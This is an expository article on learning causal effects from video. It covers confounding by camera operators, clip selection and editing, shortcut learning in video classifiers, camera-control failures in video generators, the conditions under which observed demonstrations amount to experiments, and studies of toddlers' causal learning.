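According to Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, logs from fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups qualify as substitutes for experiments because they capture what the controller knew. Human video generally does not qualify, because a model has to infer the actions from the images, with some error, and what the camera recorded differs from what the person knew. When an expert acts on unrecorded context, according to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025), the learner can recover how the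 system evolved on average under the expert's choices, but not how it responds to an action in each context.

### Which of these assumptions does video support?

Video supplies some of what these methods need. Frames come in order, and an effect can't precede its cause, which removes half of the possible arrows between events at different times. Yang and colleagues draw arrows only from one time step to the next, so their graph can't contain loops unless an effect occurs within a step. The short interval between frames also helps, because little else can happen in a thirtieth of a second. But a collision between hard objects can take less time than that, so cause and effect may appear in the same frame. Order alone also doesn't rule out a common cause, as in the example of the two lamps.

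If a learner assumes that mechanical influence requires contact, it can use visible contact to rule out many more causal models, because most pairs of objects in most frames don't touch. For example, if a hand touches a red block and the red block hits a blue one, a cup at the far end of the table probably had no part in it. The assumption fails for light switches, magnets and remote controls, and for people, who react to what they see.

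Relationships between visible events can vary across the environments in a large video collection, even though the same physical laws hold in all of them. The laws relate forces, masses and friction, but the learner sees only pictures. For example, boxes on a shop's shelves are mostly full and boxes beside a recycling bin are mostly empty, so the same visible push will have different typical results in the two places. Peters and colleagues point out more generally that a prediction based on only some of the direct causes may not be invariant.

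Two other assumptions are much less plausible. The first is that the camera shows all the relevant causes. Some are off-screen, and others, such as grip force or what the person felt when lifting the box, leave little or no visible trace. The second is that people try every action in every situation. They seldom pick up a full glass by the rim or push a pan off the stove, and the more skilled they are, the more consistently they do the same sensible thing.

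*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) shows how much an observer can lose when the demonstrator never tries one of the actions. The demonstrator always chooses an action worth 1/2. The alternative is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, but the recordings are identical in both. Any rule the observer follows will do worse than the best choice by at least 1/4 on average in at least one of these worlds. Trying the alternative once would reveal which world the observer is in.

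Meeting one of these two requirements can also make the other harder to meet. Recording more of what guided each choice makes hidden confounders less likely, but it also divides the data into narrower situations, in which a competent person nearly always does the same thing, leaving few examples of other choices. Assumptions about the mechanism can fill some of the gaps. If distance increases smoothly with force, someone who has seen a box pushed weakly and strongly can reasonably guess the result of a medium push. That guess is less reliable if the box starts to tip over at medium force.

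## How do filming, selection and editing create false causal patterns?

Unlike a weather log, which records whatever the instruments read, video depends on someone who decides where to point the camera, which clips to keep and how to cut them together. These decisions depend on events in the scene, including events that haven't happened yet. They therefore belong in the causal graph along with the events, and they can create correlations in the video that don't exist in the scene.

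### An operator who hears footsteps

In an invented example, an operator films a room with one door. In 10 per cent of moments a visitor is approaching, and every approach ends in an entrance. When the operator hears footsteps, they pan to the door 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise they pan there 5 per cent of the time, for variety. The causal graph is:

pan ← footsteps ← approaching visitor → entrance

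- Pans with footsteps make up 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 of all moments.
- Pans without footsteps make up 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045.
- P(entrance | pan) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 0.67.
- P(entrance | do(pan)) = 0.10, because swinging the camera round doesn't bring anyone down the corridor.

This is the barometer problem again, but the order of the frames makes it worse because the camera pans before the entrance. A learner who assumes that effects can't precede causes will correctly reject the idea that the entrance caused the pan, and may then conclude that the pan caused the entrance.

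If the soundtrack includes the footsteps, back-door adjustment gives the right answer. Whether or not the camera pans, someone always enters when there are footsteps and never enters without them, so the probability of an entrance, weighted by how often footsteps occur, is 0.10 either way. But silent footage doesn't record the confounder, and operators also respond to things no microphone would pick up, such as a script or the memory of an earlier take.

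The pan's only real effect is on the picture. If the camera is pointing elsewhere, the visitor comes in unseen. Forcing a pan therefore raises the chance of seeing an entrance from 0 to 0.10, but doesn't change the chance that one happens. A model that predicts pixels ought to learn this increase to 0.10, but the footage shows an entrance after 67 per cent of pans.

Real camera movements carry information about what is happening. In *Seeing without Pixels*, Xue, Grauman and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to match a camera's path through space to a description of the video, without showing it the images. For videos in which the camera followed other people or things, the network chose the right description from five options 36 or 46 per cent of the time, depending on which software had estimated the path. Guessing would give 20 per cent. The network could also tell with over 80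 per cent accuracy whether a video showed walking, but it was near chance at telling day from night. These results don't separate operators who anticipate events, and so move the camera before them, from operators who move it afterwards in response.

### Clips that someone thought worth keeping

Suppose a camera runs all day over a garden, and its owner divides the recording into one-minute clips. The cat falls off the fence in 10 per cent of clips. Independently, the washing line snaps in 10 per cent. The owner keeps a clip only if at least one of these things happens:

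cat falls → clip kept ← line snaps

| What happens in the clip | Share of all clips | Share of kept clips |
|---|---|---|
| Cat falls and line snaps | 1% | 5% |
| Only the cat falls | 9% | 47% |
| Only the line snaps | 9% | 47% |
| Neither | 81% | 0% |

The washing line snaps in 10 per cent of the kept clips where the cat falls and in all of the kept clips where it doesn't. A viewer could conclude that a falling cat protects the line, or that a snapping line keeps the cat on the fence. In the garden, neither event affects the other. The pattern comes from selection bias, as it did with the dice that always totalled seven.

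A less strict rule weakens the false effect. If the owner also keeps a random tenth of the clips in which neither event happens, the line snaps in 53 per cent of the kept clips without a fall, compared with 10 per cent of those with one. The false effect disappears if the rule depends on only one of the two events. For example, if the owner keeps every clip with a fall and a random tenth of the rest, the line snaps in 10 per cent of the kept clips in both groups.

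Selecting clips by their outcome causes a different error. If one basketball trick shot in fifty goes in and people upload only the successful ones, a viewer can learn what a successful throw looks like, but not how often trick shots miss or how the successful throws differ from the near misses.

### What the frame leaves out and the cut puts in

Framing can hide a confounder that a wider shot would record. If the shot included the corridor, a learner could see the visitor approaching and adjust for them. In a close-up of the door, the visitor seems to appear suddenly. Film-makers often want this effect. *Where to look at the movies* (Bruckert, Christie and Le Meur, 2021) describes framing, camera movement and cuts as ways of directing the audience's attention. One of the paper's clips, from *Forrest Gump*, uses camera movements to reveal actors in the scene.

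A cut can join events that had nothing to do with each other. Suppose a comedy editor has shots of a man sneezing and of a shelf collapsing, filmed on different days. The editor cuts to the collapse after 80 per cent of sneezes and after 5 per cent of other shots:

sneeze on screen → editor's choice → collapse on screen

In the film, the sneeze does affect whether a collapse comes next, because it influences the editor's choice of shot. If someone replaced the sneeze with another shot before the editor chose, the chance of a collapse coming next would fall from 80 to 5 per cent. But forcing the man to sneeze in the studio wouldn't make the shelf any more likely to fall. A learner that treats the film as a record of the studio will get the effect of sneezing wrong, even if it predicts the next shot very well.

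Cuts also change delays. If a fuse burns for a minute but the film cuts to the explosion after three seconds, a viewer will learn the right cause but expect the explosion 57 seconds too early. Cutting back and forth between places can lengthen a delay or make simultaneous events look sequential. In Bruckert and colleagues' collection of film clips, the one from *The Godfather* alternates between a quiet scene and several dramatic ones that happen at the same time. Flashbacks can show a cause after its effect. Seven of the collection's 20 clips are flashbacks or contain them, though this is a sample of famous scenes, not of video in general. A learner can't use the order of frames to rule out causal arrows unless it first works out when the events in each shot took place.

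### Classifiers that learned the camera

Most of the experimental evidence comes from classifiers, which label clips. A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that correlates with the label but doesn't cause it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) gives the example of recognising a car by the road behind it. The shortcut works as long as new images resemble the training images.

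Relying on a shortcut is a different error from wrongly predicting the effect of an intervention. Someone who uses a camera pan to forecast that a visitor will enter is relying on a shortcut, but their forecast of 67 per cent is correct. They make the second error if they expect a visitor 67 per cent of the time after panning the camera themselves. The classifier studies below test only for shortcuts.

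In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (2018), Wei, Lim and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. Its only input was how each part of the picture moved between frames. On UCF101, a standard collection of clips of human actions, the network was right 98 per cent of the time.

Part of this success came from the black borders on about 46 per cent of the clips. Compression had left the borders not quite black, and their faint changes over time looked different in reverse. When the researchers blanked out the borders, accuracy fell to 90 per cent. Among the clips on which the network was most confident, they then found groups in which the camera consistently tilted down or zoomed in. These habits of camera operators reveal the direction of time because a zoom in becomes a zoom out when reversed. For the clips that software could stabilise, removing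 the camera motion cut accuracy from 88 to 75 per cent, though distortion from the stabilising may have caused some of this drop.

Compression itself seemed to reveal little about whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. The researchers took clips stored without compression between frames and made copies compressed in forward and reverse order. Accuracy stayed at 58 to 59 per cent whichever version they used for training or testing.

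The network had also learned how things move in the world. After the researchers removed the borders and camera motion from 147,000 Flickr clips, a network trained on them could tell forward from backward playback 81 per cent of the time, the same as human viewers. Falling water and walking people were among its clearest cues. It also identified the reversal in 76 per cent of 67 film clips that directors had shown backwards, compared with 80 per cent for humans.

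A more serious failure appears in *Automatic evaluation of herding behavior in towed fishing gear using end-to-end training* (Guðfinnsson, Vilhjálmsson and colleagues, 2023), which used a small data set of 624 underwater clips, each about a second long. The clips came from a camera on a fishing trawl that used lasers to herd fish. Networks had to tell whether a fish reacted to the lasers, didn't react, or wasn't there. The best one was right 63 per cent of the time, well above the one third expected from guessing, but maps of the pixels that influenced the answers mostly highlighted the laser lines and rarely the fish.

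The explanation seems to be how operators steered the camera. They turned it by remote control to watch the fish, which moved the laser lines around the picture. The researchers sorted the clips into 16 camera views. The three classes were about equally common overall but very unequal within most views, and the network usually predicted the most common class in each view. The study doesn't establish why view and behaviour were related. The operators may have turned the camera in response to the fish, or both may simply have changed over the two hours of recording. Splitting the clips randomly into training and test sets wouldn't expose the problem, because both sets contained the same views.

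The same networks used other shortcuts. Before the researchers cropped out the time stamp, the maps highlighted the day and the minute. When the researchers padded short clips with blank frames, the network labelled every padded clip as a reaction with 100% confidence, because reaction clips were shorter on average.

The place where a video was shot can also reveal the action. In *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) paired each of 5,070 clips of wild chimpanzees, filmed by 389 fixed cameras, with a clip from the same camera in which no chimpanzee appeared. They trained one set of networks on the chimpanzee clips and another on the empty ones, giving each empty clip the behaviour labels of its partner. They then tested both sets of networks on clips with chimpanzees. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when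 a network ranks the clips that show a given behaviour above those that don't.

| Training data for the best network | Cameras also used in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with chimpanzees | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| Empty clips | 32.7 | 24.0 |
| No images, only how common each behaviour is | 14.7 | 14.9 |

A network whose training clips for this task contained no chimpanzees got almost two thirds of the normal score. Part of what it learned is true, since chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed at termite mounds. The lower scores at new cameras suggest that another part was specific to the training locations. *The PanAf-SBR Dataset* (2026) reports a similar dependence on background for the social behaviour of great apes. Removing the background lowered mean average precision from 49.7 to 28.1, though other measures taken at a fixed confidence threshold improved.

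A better test changes the background and keeps the action the same. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) did this by rendering computer-generated people performing 200 recorded movements, covering 20 actions, from two distances and against three backgrounds. It tested five classifiers trained on real video. They recognised jogging and cartwheels about equally well against every background, but their accuracy on golf and celebrating depended heavily on the background. When the background was an autumn park, the classifiers tended to give one of a few answers, such as golf, whatever the person was doing. Since nothing else in the clip changed, the background must have caused the change in the answer.

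Full-body actions were also harder to recognise when the camera was one metre away instead of six, while small actions such as drinking were easier. This does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, because a close camera cuts off limbs that a viewer needs to see to recognise full-body actions.

### Asking a generator to move the camera

A video generator can wrongly predict the effect of an intervention, because a user can specify a camera movement and the generator has to show what would follow. In *DreamTour*, Sastry, Karumuri and colleagues (2026) tested five generators on 24 computer-made images. They asked for the camera to move left, right, forwards or upwards, asked for it to stay still, or did not specify a movement. Three generators took the request as text and two received an exact camera path. The table gives average sideways travel over about five seconds, in frames 512 pixels wide.

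| Generator | Form of request | Drift with no request | Asked to go right | Asked to go left | Images where it obeyed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 2 px | 59 px right | 62 px left | 87.5% |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | Text | 31 px | 30 px left | 29 px left | 0% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | Text | 13 px | 14 px right | 13 px right | 0% |
| SANA-WM | Path | 1 px | 45 px right | 49 px left | 100% |
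| Lyra 2.0 | Path | 0 px | 142 px right | 146 px left | 100% |

SANA-Video went left on average whether the request was for left or right. To test whether the images caused this, the researchers mirrored them. The unrequested drift reversed for only one of the 24 images, so the generator seems to have learned a bias toward one direction. CogVideoX's drift reversed for 11 of the 24, which suggests that image content had more influence. The researchers didn't trace either tendency to the training videos, but camera operators' habits are an obvious possible cause.

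These failures show that the generator doesn't carry out the intervention it was given, moving the camera, but not whether it has learned a false effect of camera movement on the scene.

*AC3D* by Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence for a false belief of that kind. To teach a generator to follow a camera path, researchers need videos whose path is known. Software can estimate the path from the images, but it often fails when people or objects are moving. The clips with known paths therefore mostly show still scenes, as in RealEstate10K, the most common collection. A generator fine-tuned on these clips followed camera paths, but its scenes had less motion than before. Bahmani and colleagues hypothesize that it had learned to treat a camera path as a signal that nothing else should move.

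This is selection bias, because whether a clip entered the training set depended on how much moved in it. It also produces a false prediction about an intervention, that panning across a busy street would stop the traffic. When the researchers added 20,000 clips of moving scenes filmed by stationary cameras, the motion came back. This result fits their hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations.

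Other papers describe the same problem. *CamCo* (2024) warns that a generator trained on too few moving scenes can end up producing only static ones, and it uses 12,000 clips with plenty of object motion to prevent this. *CameraCtrl II* (2025) compared training with and without moving scenes and found that including them was crucial. *CameraNoise* (2026) reports that GEN3C, a rival generator, still produced almost entirely static scenes, but it bases this on examples from four scenarios, not on a measurement.

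### Which remedies work?

A fixed camera removes the operator's pans, but not the choice of location, as the chimpanzee results show, or the choice of when to record. The chimpanzee cameras started recording when something moved, which is much like the garden owner's rule of keeping a clip if at least one thing happens. Continuous recording avoids this selection. A wide, continuous shot also lets researchers simulate pans by moving a smaller window across the picture at random. An entrance would then follow 10 per cent of the simulated pans to the door, which is the correct interventional answer.

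Several views help if one of them shows a cause that the others miss. A second camera in the corridor would record the approaching visitor. If three more cameras were pointed at the door instead, they would miss the approach, and an entrance would still follow 67 per cent of the operator's pans.

Telling the model how the camera moved, known as conditioning on camera pose, helps it separate the camera's movement from the movement of objects. Without this information, the model may confuse the two, as can methods that infer latent actions from video. The two generators that received exact camera paths obeyed every left or right request. But knowing the path doesn't remove confounding. A model trained on the operator's footage and told to pan to the door could still show a visitor 67 per cent of the time, because that is how often a visitor appeared after a pan in its training data. Sastry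 and colleagues measured where the camera went, but not whether people appeared too often when it got there. Paired tests could check this by starting a generator twice from the same frame and changing only the action.

Mixing footage from different sources helps only if the sources differ in how they decide when to pan. If all operators listen for footsteps, adding more operators won't change the result. Suppose instead that half the footage comes from a machine that pans just as often but at random. In the pooled data, an entrance follows 38 per cent of pans, which is closer to the truth but still wrong. A learner does better to keep the sources separate, because it can then see that an entrance follows 67 per cent of pans in one source and 10 per cent in the other. It could reject the pan as a stable cause by the invariance test described earlier.

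A variable background can also be worth keeping. Brookes and colleagues improved recognition at new locations by subtracting the features of the empty clip from those of the chimpanzee clip. This raised one network's score from 30.9 to 36.3, but the same network scored 39.2 when given both sets of features. Whether the background is a shortcut or useful context depends on the model's task.

Head-mounted cameras need no separate operator. But the wearer becomes the operator, and people usually look at a thing just before they act on it. Suppose someone in a kitchen intends to lift the kettle in 10 per cent of moments and always does so. They look at it in 95 per cent of those moments and in 10 per cent of the others:

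look at kettle ← intention → kettle rises

The kettle then rises after 51 per cent of looks. If a noise makes the person look at the kettle at a random moment, the figure is 10 per cent. This example assumes that looking has no effect of its own, which is a simplification because sight also guides the hand.

Xue and colleagues found that head movements reveal much about what the wearer of a camera is doing. From the camera's path alone, they could identify which of eight activities was under way 71 per cent of the time, and over 90 per cent for basketball and bouldering. In physical activities, they could also pick the right description from five 46 per cent of the time when the wearer's camera didn't show the action described. A learner could therefore mistake a turn of the head for the cause of something the hands or feet did out of shot.

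A classifier may also use static scenery as a shortcut. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) examined a classifier on kitchen video from head-mounted cameras. The classifier was about 90 per cent confident in the label "wash" even though the explanation of its answer kept less than one frame of motion on average, so it may have been recognising the sink. Only five clips had this label, and the paper proposes testing this possibility by freezing the video on one frame and checking whether the classifier stays confident.

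Head-mounted video often shows the hands. Once a model can see whether a hand is lifting the kettle, the wearer's gaze adds little to its prediction of whether the kettle will rise. But the video may not show why the wearer chose that kettle over the one beside it. If the wearer had already felt that the other was empty, the video is missing the reason for the choice, like the log of the worker who weighed the boxes off camera.

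## When does watching someone else act count as watching an experiment?

When a chemist reads about a colleague's experiment, the results are still experimental even though the chemist didn't run it. Lampinen and colleagues use this comparison to answer Pearl's argument that systems trained on recorded data can learn only associations. Internet text includes scientific articles and accounts of debugging, in which people changed something and recorded what happened, so a language model can learn from interventions it didn't make.

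Meltzoff (2007), in *Infants' Causal Learning*, notes that people can learn from others' interventions as well as their own. So the impossibility argument doesn't apply to video that shows real interventions, but it is hard to tell which of the filmed actions are interventions.

Even when the action is a real experiment, someone who reads the results may learn less than the experimenter did. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could work out the rules of three types of hidden system. The model did worse when it received the results of interventions from another run than when it chose its own. But those results came without the reasoning behind each intervention, which may explain part of the gap.

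### Conditions for an intervention

The philosopher Jim Woodward has set out what a change must be like to reveal a causal effect. Suppose a person decides to pull a lever, and we want to know whether the lever affects a machine. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions come to this:

1. The decision alone determines the lever's position.
2. The decision doesn't affect the machine by any path that bypasses the lever.
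3. Nothing that influences the decision also affects the machine by a path that bypasses the lever.
4. The decision leaves the machine's other causes unchanged.

The encyclopedia illustrates a failure of the second condition with an ineffective drug. Patients who receive it recover more often because of the placebo effect, so the experimenter's decision to treat them helps even though the drug doesn't. Similarly, if a cook always turns up the heat while adding salt, it will seem to someone watching that salt makes water boil sooner.

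The third condition fails when the person acts on information about the outcome, as the physicians did in the earlier drug example. The person may do this unknowingly, like the experimenter in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) who lets patients' health influence who gets a drug.

Woodward thinks many voluntary acts meet the conditions. Someone in an unfamiliar house who flips a wall switch a few times, and sees a light go on and off, can usually conclude that the switch controls it. He suggests that people treat their own voluntary acts as interventions by default, and that this works fairly well. Extending the same trust to other people's acts is riskier, because you usually have some idea why you flipped a switch but may not know what another person saw or heard before flipping theirs.

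### A lever that does nothing

Suppose a video shows a lever and a machine. The machine runs exactly when a lamp outside the shot is lit, which is half the time. The lever isn't connected to anything.

One demonstrator can see the lamp and pulls the lever only when it is lit:

lever ← lamp → machine

The machine runs after every pull and never runs otherwise, so P(runs | pull) = 1.0 and the lever looks perfectly effective. The demonstrator may also think so, since the lever has never failed.

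Another demonstrator tosses a coin to decide whether to pull the lever. Now the machine runs after half the pulls, which is the true value of P(runs | do(pull)). It also runs half the time when the demonstrator leaves the lever alone. An onlooker needs both figures, because the first alone could also come from a lever that makes the machine run half the time.

More footage of the first demonstrator wouldn't help, because it would look exactly the same if the lever did control the machine and the demonstrator pulled it at random. Yu proves that a hidden confounder can make two such cases indistinguishable even if every action appears in the data.

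Unfortunately, the behaviour people film most often is probably like the first demonstrator's, informed and purposeful. Drivers pull out when the road is clear, cooks take bread out when it smells done, and mechanics replace the part that sounds wrong. Such behaviour is the least like a randomised trial.

An action done for a purpose can still be a good test of its effects. Someone who turns on a tap because they are thirsty tests the tap well, since thirst doesn't affect the plumbing. But someone who knows the water is off won't bother to try, so taps will seem more reliable in the video than they are.

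### What makes other people's actions more informative

Clumsy, playful or exploratory actions can help because they depend less on what the person knows about the outcome. Suppose the demonstrator usually watches the lamp but sometimes tosses a coin instead:

| Share of decisions made by coin toss | Machine runs after a pull | Machine runs without a pull | Apparent effect of pulling |
|---|---|---|---|
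| None | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| One in ten | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| Half | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A little randomness in the pulls barely changes the averages, but it helps much more if the onlooker can tell which pulls were random. For example, a toddler pulling the lever for fun probably isn't watching the lamp, and the machine will run after only half of those pulls.

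Woodward suggests that involuntary behaviour may be less likely than voluntary action to count as an intervention. For example, someone who trips might knock the lever and jolt the machine at the same time, which would violate the second condition.

Seeing the reason for each choice also helps, but it may not be enough. If the camera shows the lamp and the demonstrator pulls the lever whenever it is lit and never when it is dark, the onlooker can't tell whether the lamp or the lever runs the machine. Because the confounder is visible, a small amount of randomness is enough to separate the two. If the demonstrator tosses a coin for one decision in ten, a thousand decisions will include about 25 pulls with the lamp dark and 25 occasions when it is lit and nobody pulls. The machine never runs when the lever is pulled with the lamp dark and always runs when the lamp is lit and nobody pulls, so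 the lever has no effect.

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied a related problem with several agents. When two people always press their buttons together and a door then opens, an onlooker can't tell which button matters. But if each person sometimes presses at random, the onlooker will eventually see each button pressed alone.

Ghosh mixed random actions into expert demonstrations of three simulated coordination tasks, then used the data to train world models, which predict how a scene develops. As the share of random actions grew, the recovered causal graphs contained fewer errors. Prediction errors also fell, by up to a factor of about a hundred when the agents later behaved adversarially. The varied actions seem to have mattered more than the graph, since a model without a graph generally predicted as well as one with it when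 both were trained on the same data. The graph did help when agents saw only part of the scene or the layout was new.

These results assume that the agents' hidden intentions affect what happens next only through their recorded actions. The hidden lamp breaks this assumption because it runs the machine directly. Adding a few random pulls to the lever video would therefore not fix it unless the onlooker could tell which pulls were random.

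Watching many people can help even when the lamp stays hidden, if their habits differ. Suppose Ana pulls the lever only when the lamp is lit, while Ben pulls it when the lamp is lit and also half the time when it is dark.

- Ana pulls on 50 per cent of occasions, and the machine runs on 50 per cent.
- Ben pulls on 75 per cent of occasions, and the machine still runs on 50 per cent.

Ben's extra pulls have no effect. This comparison uses the demonstrator's identity as an instrument, so the usual conditions apply. In particular, the lamp must be lit equally often for Ana and Ben, and their habits must differ.

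Differences between people can also warn of a hidden confounder. The machine runs after all of Ana's pulls but only two thirds of Ben's. Since both use the same lever and machine, either their circumstances differ or at least one of them is responding to something the camera doesn't show.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses differences in demonstrators' habits for a harder task, which is to recover actions that nobody recorded. It treats each demonstrator's results as a different mixture of the same few action effects. To separate those effects, it assumes that, given what the learner can see, a demonstrator's identity affects what happens next only through the action. Ana and Ben would violate this assumption because their pulls have different success rates.

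### Explanations

A demonstrator's explanation, such as "I pull it when the lamp comes on," can settle questions that the actions leave open. Lampinen and colleagues found this in an experiment with simulated objects. During training, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the agents couldn't tell from this alone which feature mattered. They learned by imitating an expert while also predicting explanations that mentioned one feature. In a later test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture tended to choose the one with the unique texture.

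The explanations determined what the agents learned, so a wrong explanation could have misled them, and the actions would have given them no evidence against it. The experiment didn't directly involve causal interventions, so it is only indirect evidence that narration would help with something like the lever.

Demonstrators can't explain influences they don't know about. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden factors that an expert sees and acts on from noise that affects the action without the expert seeing it. The demonstrator sees the lamp and could mention it, but might not notice a vibration that moves both their hand and the machine. Woodward's experimenter, who favours some patients without realising it, might sincerely say that the choices were random.

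### When nobody labels the interventions

Video rarely shows which events were interventions. A learner can sometimes work this out, because interventions leave different patterns depending on which variable they change. Suppose a dial controls a gauge. Turning the dial to an unusual value moves the gauge, but forcing the gauge to an unusual value leaves the dial where it was. Readings that include both cases suggest that the dial affects the gauge, even if nobody recorded which one was set by hand.

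*Differentiable Causal Discovery Under Latent Interventions* (Faria, Martins and Figueiredo, 2022) turns this idea into a method. The method assumes that all the data come from one causal graph, but that unknown interventions changed some variables in some samples. A neural network learns the graph while sorting the samples into groups.

The researchers tested it on simulated systems of ten variables. Each data set had 10,000 samples, divided about equally between undisturbed cases and interventions on each variable. The table shows the average number of errors in the recovered graph when interventions set a variable to a random value. A missing or extra arrow counts as one error and a reversed arrow as two.

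| System | Interventions ignored | Interventions unlabelled | Samples grouped by intervention | Groups and changed variables known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few arrows, linear | 10.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Few arrows, non-linear | 13.7 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Many arrows, linear | 39.6 | 27.2 | 24.1 | 15.6 |
| Many arrows, non-linear | 37.5 | 35.8 | 30.3 | 27.7 |

Inferring the interventions gave a lower average error than ignoring them in all twelve settings that Faria and colleagues tried, including the four above. But some gains were small, and results varied a lot between systems. The sparser graphs had roughly one arrow per variable, so a graph with no arrows would have had an error of about 10. By that standard, the unlabelled method did well on the sparse linear systems and poorly on the sparse non-linear ones.

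It did better on systems of two variables, where it usually found the right graph even though observational data alone could not identify that graph. On real measurements of proteins in cells, different versions of the method came close to the best competing method on each of two accuracy measures.

Unlabelled interventions can also be enough in some systems. Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, considered linear systems with Gaussian noise in which each intervention changes one variable. They proved that, with enough data, an algorithm can separate the mixture into its original parts. Weaker interventions require more samples because they are harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. With a separate sample of undisturbed data and a further assumption, the learner can then narrow the graph down as far as it could with unmixed data,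 though the direction of some arrows may remain unknown.

Both methods assume there are no hidden common causes, so neither would solve the lever problem. An intervention breaks the link between a variable and its usual causes even when it isn't labeled as an intervention, but the demonstrator who follows the lamp never breaks that link.

### How many experiments are enough?

A surprisingly small number of well-chosen experiments can determine a causal graph. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, considered what an experiment reveals about any two variables. Randomising just one of them shows whether it directly affects the other. Randomising neither shows whether they are directly linked, but not necessarily in which direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about a link between them.

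If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to learn a causal graph of N variables, and in the worst case all of them are needed. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the number needed drops to log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. That means four experiments instead of seven for eight variables, and 10 instead of 999 for a thousand. With eight variables, one can number them from 0 to 7 in binary and run one experiment for each of the three digits, randomising the variables that have a 1 in that place. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises exactly one of the pair. The fourth experiment is watching the system without intervening.

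Each experiment here means enough trials to establish which variables are independent, not a single action. The result also assumes no hidden common causes, selection bias or feedback loops.

Eberhardt and colleagues counted experiments for someone who can choose what to randomise. People who watch others can't choose, and the actions they see may repeat the same few tests. Household videos might show thousands of people turning on taps, but hardly anyone closing the valve under the sink.

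## What do children learn about causes by watching other people?

Small children also have to learn from actions they didn't choose. Adults turn on taps and open jars in front of them long before they can do these things themselves. Psychologists have tested whether it matters that a person is acting by showing children the same sequence of events with and without someone producing it.

Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik studied how young children learn causes by watching an adult in *Learning About Causes From People* (2012). Their follow-up, *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds* (2015), describes the basic design. An adult did the same thing to each of two objects, but only one object set off an effect some distance away. The adult never said what caused what. When their turn came, 24-month-olds used the effective object and looked towards the effect before it happened.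 In another experiment, the same events occurred together without anyone acting, and two-year-olds were less likely to infer a cause. *The case of CAUSE*, a paper on how the brain might represent causation, treats this contrast as evidence that human action helps people learn causes from what they see.

### The block that moved by itself

Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, studied what toddlers fail to learn from watching events that nobody causes. Toddlers (average age 24 months) and preschoolers (average age 47 months) watched a block slide along a stage by itself until it touched a second block, the base. A toy aeroplane, joined to the base by an orange wire, then lit up and spun. After four such trials, the block touched the base and nothing happened. Sixteen of the 18 toddlers and 16 of the 18 preschoolers still looked at the aeroplane, so nearly all of them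 had learned to predict that it would turn on.

The experimenter then handed over the block and asked the child to make the toy go. Ten of the 16 remaining preschoolers pushed the block to the base unprompted, but none of the 16 toddlers did so in a minute of play. When the experimenter slid the block most of the way, 14 toddlers finished the movement, but none of them then looked at the aeroplane. Fourteen of the 16 preschoolers looked at it after moving the block themselves. Looking was the main measure because a child can push a block without expecting anything to happen.

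Further experiments with toddlers changed what they saw or heard:

| What the toddlers saw or heard | Expected their own action to work |
|---|---|
| Block moves by itself | 0 of 14 |
| The same, but the toy never fails | 1 of 14 |
| An adult's hand moves the block | 13 of 16 |
| Block moves by itself, then an adult's hand moves it once and the toy fails | 9 of 16 |
| Block moves by itself, and the toy is plugged directly into the base | 11 of 16 |
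| "The block can make it go", then "Can you make it go?" | 8 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you turn on the toy?" | 10 of 16 |
| Neutral remarks about the block | 1 of 16 |

The neutral remarks did encourage toddlers to act. Six of the 16 who heard them pushed the block to the base unprompted, but only one then looked at the toy. Talking about the block seems to have drawn attention to it, while only the causal wording made toddlers expect an effect.

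Bonawitz and colleagues didn't assign children at random across the experiments, so some differences could reflect who took part, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0 of 14 versus 13 of 16.

The toddlers' caution about the self-moving block was in one sense correct. An assistant behind the stage slid the block with a lever and switched on the aeroplane with a button:

block moves ← assistant → aeroplane spins

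The block had no effect, so the preschoolers were wrong to expect one. Still, pushing it would have been an easy way to find out, and only one of 31 toddlers tried this unprompted in the two experiments without extra cues. The assistant also controlled everything when the adult seemed to move the block. The adult was only resting her hand on it, so toddlers who thought she was moving it had inferred a cause that didn't exist.

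Several explanations could fit these results. Toddlers may treat another person's action as an intervention, from which they can infer what their own action would do. Their concept of cause may cover only what is done by agents, meaning those who can act towards a goal. They may copy people without inferring any cause. Or they may understand what the block does but find it hard to act on that knowledge.

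### Do toddlers know more than they can show?

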